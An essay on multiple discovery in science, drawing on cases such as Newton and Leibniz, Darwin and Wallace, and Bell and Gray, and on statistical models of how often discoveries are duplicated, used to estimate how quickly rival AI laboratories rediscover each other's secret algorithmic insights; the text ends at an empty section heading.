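# Multiple discovery and how quickly rival AI projects rediscover each other's insights

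## What multiple discovery is and why it bears on AI leads

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Sociologists and historians have argued over the pattern for more than a century, mostly to settle how far science depends on geniuses. It also matters for competition in artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose a leading AI company finds a way to train its models with half the computing power and keeps it secret. Its owners, and any government that counts on the company's lead, will want to know how long it will be the only one with the method. That depends partly on security and the loyalty of its employees. It also depends on how soon a rival with similar knowledge, staff and machines would find the method without a leak, which security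 measures cannot prevent.

### Merton's thesis and the rare individual

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used "multiples" for discoveries that scientists make independently of one another, whether in the same month or many years apart. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team ever makes. Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem, either because society needs an answer or because earlier scientific work led to it.

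Merton named more than a dozen earlier writers who had had the same idea, and pointed to a list of some 150 cases that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published in 1922. Francis Galton had made a similar observation in the nineteenth century, writing in *English Men of Science* that vague ideas float about in conversation and literature until some quicker mind sees them clearly.

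Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, put the thesis in a stronger form. He held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples" and that singletons are the "residual cases" that need special explanation, as quoted in the University of Turku blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*. His evidence included the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished that others later made again. Scientists also worry a great deal about being beaten to a result, which suggests that a typical singleton is a multiple that somebody cut short by publishing. The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counted this argument from scientists' worry among Merton's more plausible ones. It is still indirect, since scientists could be wrong about what their rivals would have done. The strong thesis is also hard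 to refute, because its defender can always say of a singleton that a second discoverer was on the way.

The opposing view, which historians call the heroic theory, is that major advances depend on rare individuals. *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, collects candidates for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Its leading example is Claude Shannon's information theory, the mathematics of how much information a channel can carry. According to the post, the nearest earlier work was Harry Nyquist's, which came twenty years before and had none of the core ideas, and nobody seems to have come much closer in between. A reply to the post objects that when a discovery has only one known discoverer, competitors may have been close behind but never had the chance to publish. This objection is weaker against the Shannon case than against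 most, because the argument there rests on the two decades when the problem was still open, not on the lack of rival publications after he solved it. But without knowing how many people were working on the problem in those decades, we can't tell whether the idea was very hard or hardly anyone was looking for it.

Merton thought the two theories did not really conflict. He described a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken a "considerable array" of them. The dispute about inevitability then becomes a question of how many researchers, of what ability, would have to work for how long.

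For the holder of a secret, all that matters is how long rivals will take to find it. An insight that rivals are certain to find in twenty years is inevitable in Merton's sense, but in a race between AI companies it is effectively exclusive. Even a short delay can matter if discoveries build on each other. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion imagines a field where the important discoveries must come in a fixed order, so whoever makes one a year early can bring forward the ones that follow. A project that uses its head start to find the next insight may therefore stay ahead after the original secret has lost its value.

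### What an algorithmic insight is

Developers build modern AI systems from computing power, data and algorithms. They train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. This takes a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the total amount of calculation is called training compute. Frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that train models at or near the highest level of ability anyone has reached.

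Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, define algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They sort them by where they enter a model's life:

- Some improve the model before or during its main training. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, belongs here, as do better ways of cleaning data at scale.
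- Others come after the main training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more useful.
- A further group makes a finished model cheaper to run or better at its task, for example by storing its weights at lower precision or by having it reason step by step.

The definition covers the idea and the practical knowledge needed to make it work. It excludes the chips, the raw data, the trained weights and whatever the whole field already knows. The last exclusion matters because most of what laboratories have in common is public knowledge, and an undisclosed insight is a small addition to it.

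Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. At that rate, an insight that halves a laboratory's compute needs is worth about eight months of the whole field's average algorithmic progress. Training compute for frontier models was also growing about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew roughly fifteenfold annually, and a laboratory could not rely on one good idea for long.

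A laboratory needs money and machines to use an insight. The RAND report notes that a stolen training recipe is of little direct use to a group without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, and the same is true of a rediscovered one. Many people might therefore have the same idea, but far fewer could shorten a rival's lead by rediscovering it. A graduate student who finds the same trick but can test it only on a small model has not closed the gap between two frontier laboratories, although she may do so as soon as she publishes.

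### How a rival comes to hold the same insight

A rival's researchers may find the same insight independently, working from what the field already knows and with no sign that anybody has succeeded.

Or they may find it after learning that somebody else has succeeded, without learning how. Knowing that it can be done is valuable in research, because much of the cost goes into approaches that fail and managers have to decide what to fund before anyone knows whether it will work. A team with this knowledge knows where to search and that the search can succeed. How much a rival learns in this way depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. A subtle training trick may leave no trace that an outsider could detect. They put the concept of reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer) at the other extreme, since outsiders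 could easily notice and reverse-engineer it. A laboratory that sells a much better product reveals that such a product is possible, even if it keeps the method secret, and it can avoid this only by holding the product back.

The remaining route is copying. The first laboratory may publish, or a rival may hire its staff or steal its code. Much of this takes no technical skill. Participants in the RAND team's 2025 workshop said that some of the most valuable insights are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They rated the human routes, such as a careless remark or a former employee, as a higher priority than any other kind of threat. Distillation is a different sort of copying, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's model and so acquires some of its ability, perhaps without understanding the method behind it.

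Unlike copying, the other two routes give evidence of how hard an insight is to find, because the rival has to work out the content itself. They need separate treatment because how quickly a team succeeds after a public demonstration is a poor guide to how long a secret would last if no outsider knew it existed.

In practice, these routes are hard to tell apart. A new recruit gives a hint by saying that his old employer "got it working", and part of the recipe by adding which of three approaches it used. A company that copied also has a motive to deny it. The owner of the secret loses exclusive possession whichever route a competitor takes, so an insight stays exclusive at most until one rediscovers it, and copying can only shorten that time.

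### Measuring the rediscovery gap

The rediscovery gap is the time between the first discovery and the next independent one, regardless of when either is published, because publication dates can mislead. Suppose laboratory A finds a training method in January 2025. In January 2026 it releases a model built with the method but doesn't explain how it was made. Laboratory B works the method out in April 2026 and publishes it in June. A no longer has a secret to protect, so it publishes in July. Judging by publication dates, B was first by a month. Counting from the release of A's model, B took three months. The rediscovery gap is fifteen months, and for the first twelve B had no hint from A's product.

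Publication also distorts the record, because people who have read about a discovery can no longer make it independently. A competitor who would have needed five more years drops the problem, and the record doesn't show that they would have succeeded. Open science therefore hides many rediscoveries that would have happened, especially slow ones, so multiples look rarer and the typical gap looks shorter than they would under secrecy. Long gaps become visible only when the first discovery was secret or overlooked. Merton noted that scientists often overlook a published idea, and somebody later has to find it again. Cases of secrecy are the closest match to an AI laboratory hiding an insight, but they have their own bias, because historians don't know about secrets that nobody ever rediscovered or disclosed.

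Estimates of how long AI leads last depend on what counts as the same discovery. Two discoveries are functionally equivalent when they differ in form but do the same job for their users. A priority dispute may depend on whether two methods are identical, but a rival laboratory only needs a model that performs as well at a similar cost. If it builds one with a different technique, the leader still loses its advantage. Counting only identical rediscoveries would therefore overstate how long leads last. Describing discoveries so loosely that each one is equivalent to some other would lead to the opposite error.

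In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to find functional equivalents by searching more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had independently displaced the same older reference. Displacement means roughly that later authors cited the new work instead of the old. They concluded that breakthroughs emerge as multiples and not as singular events, which supports Merton's central claim. Displacement is a rough sign of equivalence, though, since two papers can supersede an older one for different purposes. For an AI method, we can apply a stricter test by asking whether the second method gives its users about the same ability for about the same resources.

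Before any historical case can say something about AI leads, it has to answer four questions:

1. What knowledge, tools and resources did the discoverers share?
2. How many people or teams were searching?
3. What did the second discoverer know about the first?
4. How long was the rediscovery gap?

Historians can usually reconstruct the shared inputs, and they can often work out the gap between discoveries from notebooks or declassified files. It is harder to count the searchers because, as Merton conceded, the record normally preserves the scientists who succeeded and seldom those who worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that nobody really knows how many scientists, of what competence, it takes to make a solution probable within a given time. He warned funders that if they cut "wasteful duplication" down to a single grant, a discovery that had looked inevitable may not come for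 a while. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, where few organisations can afford the largest experiments. Even if all rivals have the same inputs, a secret may last much longer when the only rival is working on something else than when a dozen well-equipped rivals are working on the same problem.

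## Calculus, natural selection and the telephone

The rediscovery gap was about nine years for the calculus and about twenty for natural selection. The rival claims to the telephone reached the United States Patent Office on the same day. Historians have letters, notebooks and sworn testimony for all three, so we can answer the four questions better for these cases than for most. The documents also show that some of the familiar dates are less certain than they seem.

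### Newton and Leibniz

Calculus is a set of rules for working out how fast a quantity changes and how much it adds up to. In geometry, it gives the slope of a curve at any point and the area underneath. By the 1660s mathematicians in several countries could do this for particular curves, using a different trick for each. Newton and Leibniz each found general rules and understood that finding slopes and finding areas are opposite operations.

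Newton worked out his version of calculus, the method of fluxions, in 1665 and 1666. Leibniz reached the first idea of his differential calculus in Paris in October 1675. Hall (1980), in *Philosophers at War*, a history of the quarrel between the two men, puts the gap at "precisely nine years", counting from a tract dated October 1666. The evidence doesn't support that precision, because the date looks like a later addition, squeezed onto the page and perhaps in a different ink, according to the historians Niccolò Guicciardini and Scott Mandelbrote in their description of Newton's *Early Papers* at Cambridge. They have the same doubt about a related result dated 13 November 1665. Firmer evidence comes from *On Analysis*, a summary of some of Newton's methods, which his Cambridge colleague Isaac Barrow sent to the London mathematician John Collins on 31 July 1669, according to Cambridge Digital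 Library's *Papers Relating to the dispute Respecting the Invention of Fluxions*. So Newton was ahead by at least six years, and probably by nine or ten.

The curve y = x² is enough to show how the two methods differ. Newton imagined x and y as quantities in motion. Call their speeds p and q (he later wrote them as dotted letters). In a tiny moment of time, o, x grows by po and y grows by qo, and the new values must still satisfy the equation:

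y + qo = (x + po)² = x² + 2xpo + p²o²

Subtracting y = x² and dividing by o leaves q = 2xp + p²o. Newton dropped the last term because o is vanishingly small. The slope is the ratio of the two speeds, q/p, which equals 2x.

Leibniz did without motion and time. He wrote dx for the difference between two neighbouring values of x, and dy for the matching change in y:

dy = (x + dx)² − x² = 2x·dx + (dx)²

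He threw away (dx)² as too small to count, which gives dy/dx = 2x.

At x = 3 both methods give a slope of 6. Arithmetic with a step of 0.01 gives (3.01² − 3²)/0.01 = 6.01, and the answer gets closer to 6 as the step shrinks. Neither man could properly justify dropping the small term. Hall calls Leibniz's argument for dropping it naive and adds that Newton sometimes argued the same way.

Newton's and Leibniz's versions of calculus are about as clear a case of functional equivalence as history offers. Writing anonymously in 1712, Newton held that his moments and Leibniz's differences "differ only in the names they gave things". The names still mattered to users. Most of the notation in modern calculus is Leibniz's, and his followers, above all Johann Bernoulli, turned the method into a practical way to solve hard problems. Someone who rediscovers an idea may end up with a more useful version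 than the first discoverer's.

Both men started from published mathematics, especially Descartes's practice of describing curves by equations and a generation of work on tangents and areas. They didn't read all the same books. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had steered Leibniz toward mathematics in Paris, and Leibniz learned a good deal from reading Blaise Pascal.

Few people were in a position to discover calculus. Apart from Newton, the most able mathematician in Britain was probably James Gregory, a Scot who had found many results on infinite series (endless sums that approach a fixed value). He died in the same month that Leibniz made his discovery. Publishing mathematics also lost money. Hall reports that London publishers were selling off mathematical books for ninepence that had cost five shillings each to produce, which is one reason so much English work stayed in manuscript.

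The later quarrel centred on what Leibniz knew of Newton's work. Leibniz first visited London early in 1673 and then corresponded with Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society. Through Oldenburg he received hints of Newton's and Gregory's results, but the encyclopedia article *Leibniz* describes these as general and Leibniz as too much of a novice to understand them. In 1675 Oldenburg sent him a list of the English series, without the methods or proofs. Leibniz made so little of it that when two of Newton's series reached him again a year later, he seems to have forgotten that he had already received them. The German traveller Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus came to Paris from London in the autumn of 1675 and could have brought secrets. But Leibniz's notes record only casual talk in early October and no detailed mathematical discussion before the end of November, by which time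 Leibniz already had the calculus.

Leibniz knew that the English were very good at series, so he had some knowledge that a neighbouring problem could be solved. As far as anyone can tell, he did not know that Newton had a general method for slopes and areas.

Newton's two famous letters came later. He wrote the shorter one in June 1676, and it reached Leibniz on 16 August. It contained the binomial theorem and eleven pages of results on series, but nothing about fluxions. The longer letter, finished in October, ran to nineteen pages. In it Newton mentioned a general method for tangents and for maxima and minima, but he hid its foundation in an anagram, a count of each letter in a sentence he didn't disclose. Such an anagram lets its writer prove later that he had the idea while revealing almost nothing to a reader. Oldenburg held the letter back until he found a safe way to send it, and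 it reached Leibniz only in late June 1677. In his reply, Leibniz openly explained dx and dy.

Leibniz visited London again between the two letters. Newton noted in a draft, now in the Cambridge Digital Library, that Leibniz stayed for a week in October 1676 and left before the longer letter could reach him. During that visit Collins let him read *On Analysis*, which touches on differentiation. Leibniz's surviving notes on it fill thirteen printed pages and are all about series. Hall's explanation is that he passed over the remarks on differentiation because they contained nothing new to him.

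Hall also considers a subtler charge, that Leibniz might have found the first rule by himself and then borrowed the rest. After finding that rule, he still had to work out how to handle complicated expressions and how to run the rules backwards to find areas. The notes are strong evidence against borrowing, and so is the state of Newton's own work, since in 1676 his treatment of areas was not developed enough to be much use to Leibniz.

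Newton still came to believe that Leibniz had plagiarized him. His supporter John Keill hinted as much in the Royal Society's journal for 1708, and in 1711 Leibniz complained to the Society, whose president was Newton. The Society endorsed Newton's claims at a meeting on 24 April 1712 and published its report, the *Commercium Epistolicum*, early in 1713. Cambridge Digital Library describes the report as "almost entirely the work of the man it claimed to vindicate". Newton chose the documents, drafted the verdict and then reviewed the report anonymously.

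Newton was right that he had discovered calculus first, but his case that Leibniz had plagiarized it depended on false dates. He believed that the June letter had left London on 6 July 1676, which would have given Leibniz weeks to study it before answering. It actually left on 26 July, and Leibniz replied the day after it arrived. In another draft, Newton claimed that Oldenburg had sent Leibniz a collection of Gregory's correspondence, including a letter that described what the method of fluxions could do. According to Hall, that collection never left London.

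Newton had been fairer in 1687, when he acknowledged in the *Principia* that Leibniz had found a similar method, though he did so partly to protect himself. In a Latin note transcribed by the Newton Project, Newton explained that he had added the acknowledgement so that nobody would think his own result was borrowed, since Leibniz had published in 1684 without mentioning their letters. Hall regards Leibniz's independence as certain, which is hard to dispute because nearly everything Newton's side accused Leibniz of reading reached him after October 1675.

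### Darwin and Wallace

Natural selection explains how species change without anyone directing them. Living things vary, and more of them are born than can survive. Those with helpful variations tend to live longer and leave more offspring, so these variations spread over many generations.

Charles Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in July 1837, a few months after returning from his voyage on HMS *Beagle*. On 28 September 1838 he wrote down his reaction to Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which argues that people multiply faster than their food supply. Darwin saw that the same pressure acts on every plant and animal, and that it would preserve some variations and destroy others. He wrote a 35-page pencil sketch of the theory in 1842 and an essay of some 230 pages in 1844, and left his wife instructions to have the essay published if he died. He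 then told a few friends about the theory and spent eight years studying barnacles.

Alfred Russel Wallace was fifteen when Darwin read Malthus. He had left school early, worked as a surveyor, and later paid for his travels by selling specimens to collectors. In February 1858 he was ill with a fever in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, when he remembered Malthus's argument and drew the same conclusion. He wrote it up over the next few evenings and posted it to Darwin.

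Darwin told the geologist Charles Lyell on 18 June that if Wallace had owned the 1842 sketch, "he could not have made a better short abstract". Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged a joint presentation to the Linnean Society of London on 1 July 1858. It consisted of an extract from the 1844 essay, part of a September 1857 letter from Darwin to the American botanist Asa Gray, and Wallace's manuscript. Darwin stayed away because his baby son had just died. Nobody had consulted Wallace, who was in New Guinea.

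The two men shared an unusual number of inputs:

- Both had read Malthus, and both remembered him as the trigger.
- Both had studied Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, which taught them that small causes can do enormous work over long periods. Lyell also set out at length the older theory that species change, in order to reject it.
- Each had spent years in the field in the tropics, Darwin on the *Beagle* from 1831 to 1836 and Wallace in the Amazon and then the Malay Archipelago. They had seen how closely related species replace one another from island to island or across a river.
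- Wallace had read Darwin's published journal of the voyage, so some of his raw material was Darwin's own.

These shared inputs seem to have been necessary for the discovery, but they were plainly not sufficient. Malthus had been in print since 1798 and Lyell since the early 1830s, and thousands of people had read both. Fewer had also done fieldwork in the tropics, but Darwin and Wallace were not the only ones. Thomas Huxley, who later became Darwin's leading public defender, had spent years in the tropics as a naval surgeon and knew the literature well. He recalled his reaction to the theory as "How extremely stupid not to have thought of that!"

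It is hard to say how many people were searching. The origin of species was a famous mystery, but a naturalist who proposed a natural explanation for it risked his reputation. *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous bestseller of 1844, argued that species develop from one another and drew furious criticism from scientists. It also led Wallace to take up the problem in about 1845, and he looked for a mechanism for more than ten years before he found one. Nobody has produced a list of others who were seriously trying.

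Wallace did have one hint. In 1855 he had published a paper arguing that every new species appears close, in both place and time, to an existing species that resembles it. Darwin wrote to him about it on 1 May 1857, saying that he had been working on the question for nearly twenty years and had a "distinct & tangible idea", but couldn't explain it in a letter. Wallace had this letter by September, five months before his fever. He learned from it that a respected naturalist believed he had an answer, but not whether the answer was right or where to look for it, and by then Wallace had been at work for over a decade. The letter was a much weaker signal than a rival gets from a working product.

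Some writers have accused Darwin of receiving Wallace's manuscript earlier than he admitted and taking ideas from it. Whenever it arrived, Darwin did not get the idea of natural selection from it, because he had written the idea out in 1844 and sent Gray a summary in 1857, before Wallace wrote his essay.

The theories weren't identical. Darwin relied heavily on the example of breeders, who change pigeons and dogs by choosing which ones to mate. Wallace thought domestic animals were a poor guide to wild ones, and he wrote mostly about one variety displacing another. But both men gave much the same explanation of how species could become adapted to their surroundings without a designer, and Darwin himself thought so when he read Wallace's manuscript.

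Neither Darwin nor Wallace was the first to publish the principle of natural selection. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, had stated it in 1831, mainly in the appendix to *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, a book about growing trees for warships. Nobody took it up, and in April 1860 he wrote to a gardening magazine to complain. Darwin replied in the same magazine that Matthew had anticipated his explanation "by many years", and added that it was hardly surprising if no naturalist had noticed it in such a book.

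If Matthew counts as the first discoverer of natural selection, the rediscovery gap is the seven years from 1831 to 1838, not the twenty from Darwin to Wallace. We could exclude him because he stated the principle in only a few passages and gathered almost no evidence for it, so a biologist could have done much less with his appendix than with Darwin's 1844 essay. Excluding him seems reasonable to me on the functional test, but it is a judgement.

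### Bell and Gray

Telegraph companies in the 1870s wanted to send more messages over each wire, since stringing new wires was expensive. One approach was to send several musical tones at once, each carrying its own message, and separate them by pitch at the far end. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of speech to the deaf in Boston, was working on this with money from the families of two of his pupils. So was Elisha Gray, a professional inventor in Illinois whose company supplied Western Union, the dominant telegraph firm. By 1874 they were openly competing.

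A machine that sends several tones is close to one that sends a voice, because speech is a mixture of tones. But earlier devices, such as the one Philipp Reis built in Germany in the 1860s, switched the current on and off, which reproduces the pitch of a sound but loses most of the shape of its wave. Intelligible speech requires a continuous current that rises and falls in step with the sound wave. One way to produce it is to attach a wire to a membrane and dip the wire into a conducting liquid. As the voice shakes the membrane, the wire moves deeper or shallower, which changes the electrical resistance and makes the current vary with the sound.

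On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyer filed a patent application that covered the sending of vocal sounds. On the same day Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a formal notice of intent to apply for a patent later) describing a telephone with a liquid transmitter. Neither man had yet sent an intelligible sentence. The Patent Office suspended Bell's application on 19 February to give Gray time to file in full, then lifted the suspension on the ground that Bell's papers had arrived before Gray's on the 14th. The order of arrival is still disputed. Bell received his patent on 7 March. Three days later he used a liquid transmitter to call his assistant, Thomas Watson, from the next room.

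The timing looks bad for Bell, who went to Washington in late February and, after his return, drew a transmitter resembling Gray's in his notebook on 8 March. Ten years later Zenas Wilber, the patent examiner in the case, swore that he had shown Bell the drawing in Gray's caveat and that Bell had given him a hundred dollars. Bell denied both claims under oath.

Wilber's testimony is nearly worthless. By his own account he was an alcoholic who owed money to Bell's lawyer. Lawyers for a telephone company that Bell's firm was suing drew up his confession, and he had sworn the opposite six months before. But the suspicion doesn't depend entirely on Wilber. Bell himself testified in 1879 that he had discussed the caveat with the examiner "in a general way", and he had told Gray in 1877 that he knew it had something to do with a wire vibrating in water, though the caveat was still confidential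 when he learned this.

Bell's defence was that he had no need of Gray's idea. He had been dipping vibrating wires into mercury for about three years, and his April 1875 patent for a device that sent copies of writing by telegraph shows such transmitters. His application of 14 February also describes a wire that lowers the resistance by going deeper into "mercury or some other liquid". His accusers answer that this passage is in the margin of one copy and that somebody could have added it after seeing the caveat. His defenders reply that the instrument he built follows the marginal passage and not Gray's drawing. Gray had placed both contacts close together under the liquid, while Bell's moving wire only touched the surface.

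I find Bell's defence mostly convincing on the principle, which is what matters for the rediscovery gap, and less convincing on the choice of water. On 14 August 1875, six months before either filing, Bell wrote to Gardiner Hubbard, his chief backer, urging him to patent the telephone and adding that it "might be unwise to let Gray know anything about it". So even if Bell took the liquid transmitter from Gray, he already had the larger idea. He soon gave up on liquid anyway, and the telephones his company sold used an electromagnetic transmitter.

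That letter also shows that information could have leaked in both directions. The community of electrical inventors was small, and gossip spread quickly. Bell thought Gray capable of spying on him and moved his apparatus out of a shared workshop into private rooms. There is no good evidence that Gray learned anything important, but he knew that Bell was a rival in the same line of work.

In March 1888 the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent by four votes to three. The majority rejected the charge that his lawyers had improper access to Gray's caveat. The three dissenters believed that Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had built a telephone years before either man, not that Gray had been robbed. Gray was not a party to the cases, which several telephone companies had fought to escape Bell's patent. The decision settled who could sell telephones, but it is weaker evidence about who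 learned what from whom, because the judges had to work from the same contradictory testimony as everyone since.

The Court's majority took a broad view of functional equivalence. It read Bell's patent as covering the use of a continuous, varying current to transmit speech, and not only the particular instrument in his drawings. A competitor who built a different transmitter on the same principle therefore infringed the patent.

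### Why the gaps differ

The three gaps depend a good deal on what one measures. The table gives the time between discoveries, how long the later discoverer had already spent on the problem, and the first public statement.

| Case | Gap between discoveries | Later discoverer's time on the problem | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | About 9 years, 1666 to 1675 | About 3 years | Leibniz, 1684 |
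| Natural selection | About 19 years, 1838 to 1858 | About 12 years | Joint reading, 1858, unless Matthew counts |
| Telephone | About 6 months by the surviving papers; none by filing date | About 2 years, counting work on multiple telegraphy | Bell's patent, March 1876 |

The telephone's gap is zero only when measured by filing dates. Bell's letter to Hubbard dates from August 1875, and Gray drew his telephone in a notebook on 11 February 1876, about half a year later, which is still a very short gap. The shared filing date may not be pure chance, if Bell's lawyers hurried because they had heard that Gray was about to file.

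A natural explanation is that gaps shrink when many people pursue a goal they know is valuable. The order of the cases fits this explanation. Everyone in the telegraph business knew that better use of the wires was worth a fortune, and the patent system rewarded only the winner. Mathematicians in the 1660s and 1670s knew that a general method for tangents and areas would be very valuable, but only a handful were good enough to find one, and it wouldn't make anyone rich. The question that natural selection answered was famous, but few people were looking for a natural answer, and the search was somewhat disreputable.

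The ages of the later discoverers also support this explanation. When Newton worked out fluxions, Leibniz was a law student of twenty. Leibniz took up serious mathematics only after moving to Paris in 1672, and had the calculus within about three years. Most of the nine-year gap therefore passed before another person of that ability started. Wallace, too, didn't begin until seven years after Darwin had the answer. More searchers would presumably have shortened these waits, since one of them would probably have been at work already. They would have had less effect on the time needed to solve the problem, which for Wallace was twelve years.

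Other facts fit less well. In one of the seventeenth-century multiples Hall lists, Galileo, the Englishman Thomas Harriot and possibly the German astronomer Simon Mayr all pointed telescopes at the sky in 1609. The telescope had just become available, and anyone who owned one could look up. No crowd had been competing for a known goal. A short gap between discoveries can thus come from a shared input that reaches everybody at about the same time. This may also partly explain the telephone, because Bell and Gray were both adapting recent apparatus for sending tones over wires.

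If we count Matthew, a fruit grower, as a discoverer of natural selection, the gap for natural selection falls to seven years. That is shorter than the gap for the calculus, so the ordering no longer holds. The explanation isn't well tested, because it depends on whether we include one person.

The three cases make it plausible that an AI laboratory's secret would last longer if no rival were looking for the same thing, but they can't show how much longer.

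These cases are too few to establish how quickly ideas are usually rediscovered. Suppose an idea has the same chance of being rediscovered each year. If that chance were 34%, the idea would still go nine years without rediscovery about one time in forty. If it were 0.3%, somebody would still rediscover the idea within nine years about one time in forty. A single nine-year gap like that of the calculus is therefore compatible, at the 95% level, with any yearly chance from 0.3% to 34%, a range of more than a hundredfold.

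The cases are also famous partly because they produced close finishes or bitter quarrels, so we can't infer from them how common multiple discoveries are. They involved little secrecy. Newton let Collins copy his manuscript, and Darwin described his theory to friends. Both delayed publication, but neither treated his idea as a competitive asset or knew of a rival working on it. Only Bell kept his idea secret as a company would, and he did so for months.

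## How often independent researchers duplicate a discovery

Several scholars looked beyond a few famous cases and collected every multiple discovery they could find. Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150 in 1922. Merton gathered 264 from the years 1600 to 1950. The American psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,434 after a decade of searching by hand, and Li and colleagues describe his collection as the largest to date.

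### What the lists leave out

The lists show that independent discovery happens but not how often, because the compilers collected only multiples. About one discovery in eight was a multiple if scientists made 10,000 other discoveries in the six centuries Simonton covered, but only about one in 7,000 if they made 10 million.

It is also unclear what should count as one entry. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn studied the scientists who share the credit for energy conservation, the principle that energy changes form but never disappears. He concluded that they had not really made the same discovery. In a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018), he instead described "the rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which the theory was soon put together. The economist Jacob Schmookler similarly complained in the 1960s that compilers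 file different inventions under one name, so the builders of several quite different boats all become independent inventors of "the steamboat".

This objection, that one label can cover different discoveries, is strongest for broad theories and general names. Whitty suggests that mathematicians can largely avoid it by comparing single theorems. One of his examples is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. The sequence was published in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713, so the two men clearly made the same discovery.

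Schmookler's objection also matters less for estimating how long a lead lasts than for counting duplicate discoveries. Two steamboats with different engines can carry the same passengers, so they may well be functionally equivalent. Kuhn's objection is harder to set aside, because two people who each have a different piece of a theory can't replace each other.

### A thousand apples and a thousand hands

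The historian Derek de Solla Price (1963), in *Little Science, Big Science*, suggested a way to estimate what the lists leave out. Imagine a tree with a thousand apples and a thousand blindfolded people who each reach up and grasp one at random. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several and some in none. If ideas are like the apples and researchers like the hands, the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, unconnected events. When ideas have μ discoverers on average, the chance that an idea has exactly k is

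μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

In the model, when ideas have an average of one discoverer each, 37% have none, 37% have one and 26% have more than one. The table compares the model's predictions for a thousand ideas with the 264 cases on Merton's list.

| Discoverers | Predicted, per 1,000 ideas | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | Cannot appear |
| One | 368 | Not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
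| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | Fewer than 1 | At least 8 |

The model fits the pairs, triples and quadruples impressively well for something so crude. If it is right, chance produces multiples whether or not the time is ripe for a particular idea, and more than a third of the ideas within reach are never discovered. Discoveries would then be much less inevitable than Merton argued.

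But the fit is worse than it looks. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, the ratio of quadruples to triples is μ/4, and the ratio of quintuples to quadruples is μ/5. All three ratios should therefore give roughly the same μ. For this list, the estimates rise from 0.85 to 1.3 to 1.8, although the last rests on only six cases. The list also has far more discoveries with six or more discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts.

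The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner challenged the model on other grounds in 1983. Scientists hear about a discovery and turn to something else, whereas Price's apple pickers don't know where the other hands are, so Brannigan and Wanner let the chance of a further discovery change after the first. Simonton responded with an analysis of their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986). News of a discovery surely does put off later searchers, but this should produce fewer large multiples than Price's model predicts, and the list has more.

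Li and colleagues found the same excess on a larger scale. They sorted 12,564 heavily cited papers by the reference each had displaced and used a language model to identify the multiples. Most groups were small, but a few were far larger than would be expected under a Poisson distribution. Merton's list, Simonton's list and a database of protein structures all had the same heavy tail.

They read the result as evidence that multiple discoveries aren't independent events. A simpler explanation is that ideas differ in how many people pursue them. If a hundred people work on each of a few problems, and one or none on each of most others, the combined counts will have a heavy tail even when no researcher influences another. The failure of the Poisson model is therefore good evidence that no single rate applies to all ideas, but it is little evidence of copying.

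The citation method is also a weak test of independence, because it shows that two papers replaced the same predecessor but not what either team knew about the other's work. Li and colleagues count the 1953 double helix papers by Watson and Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as a multiple. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's unpublished results, so the two discoveries were not independent by the definition used here. It is also doubtful that the discoveries were equivalent. A displacing paper shared a field label with the paper it displaced in 62% of cases, far above the 1.5% expected by chance, but the other 38% shared none.

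The method can also miss real multiples. In November 1974, Burton Richter's team and Samuel Ting's team announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and their papers, published in the same journal issue, cited each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) reports that these mutual citations pushed one of the papers from the top 1% of the displacement index to the very bottom. The index treats any later paper that cites both as still relying on older work. A search limited to high-scoring papers would therefore miss this pair.

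Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to place papers on a kind of map according to the later work that cites them, then looked for pairs from the same year that lay closest together. This gave 18,417 candidate pairs in physics. They checked by hand the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and classed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, though, the same authors had spread one result over two publications. The other 34 acknowledged an independent rival. An automatic count can therefore be about twice too high even when the software correctly finds papers that belong together.

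### Counts that include singletons

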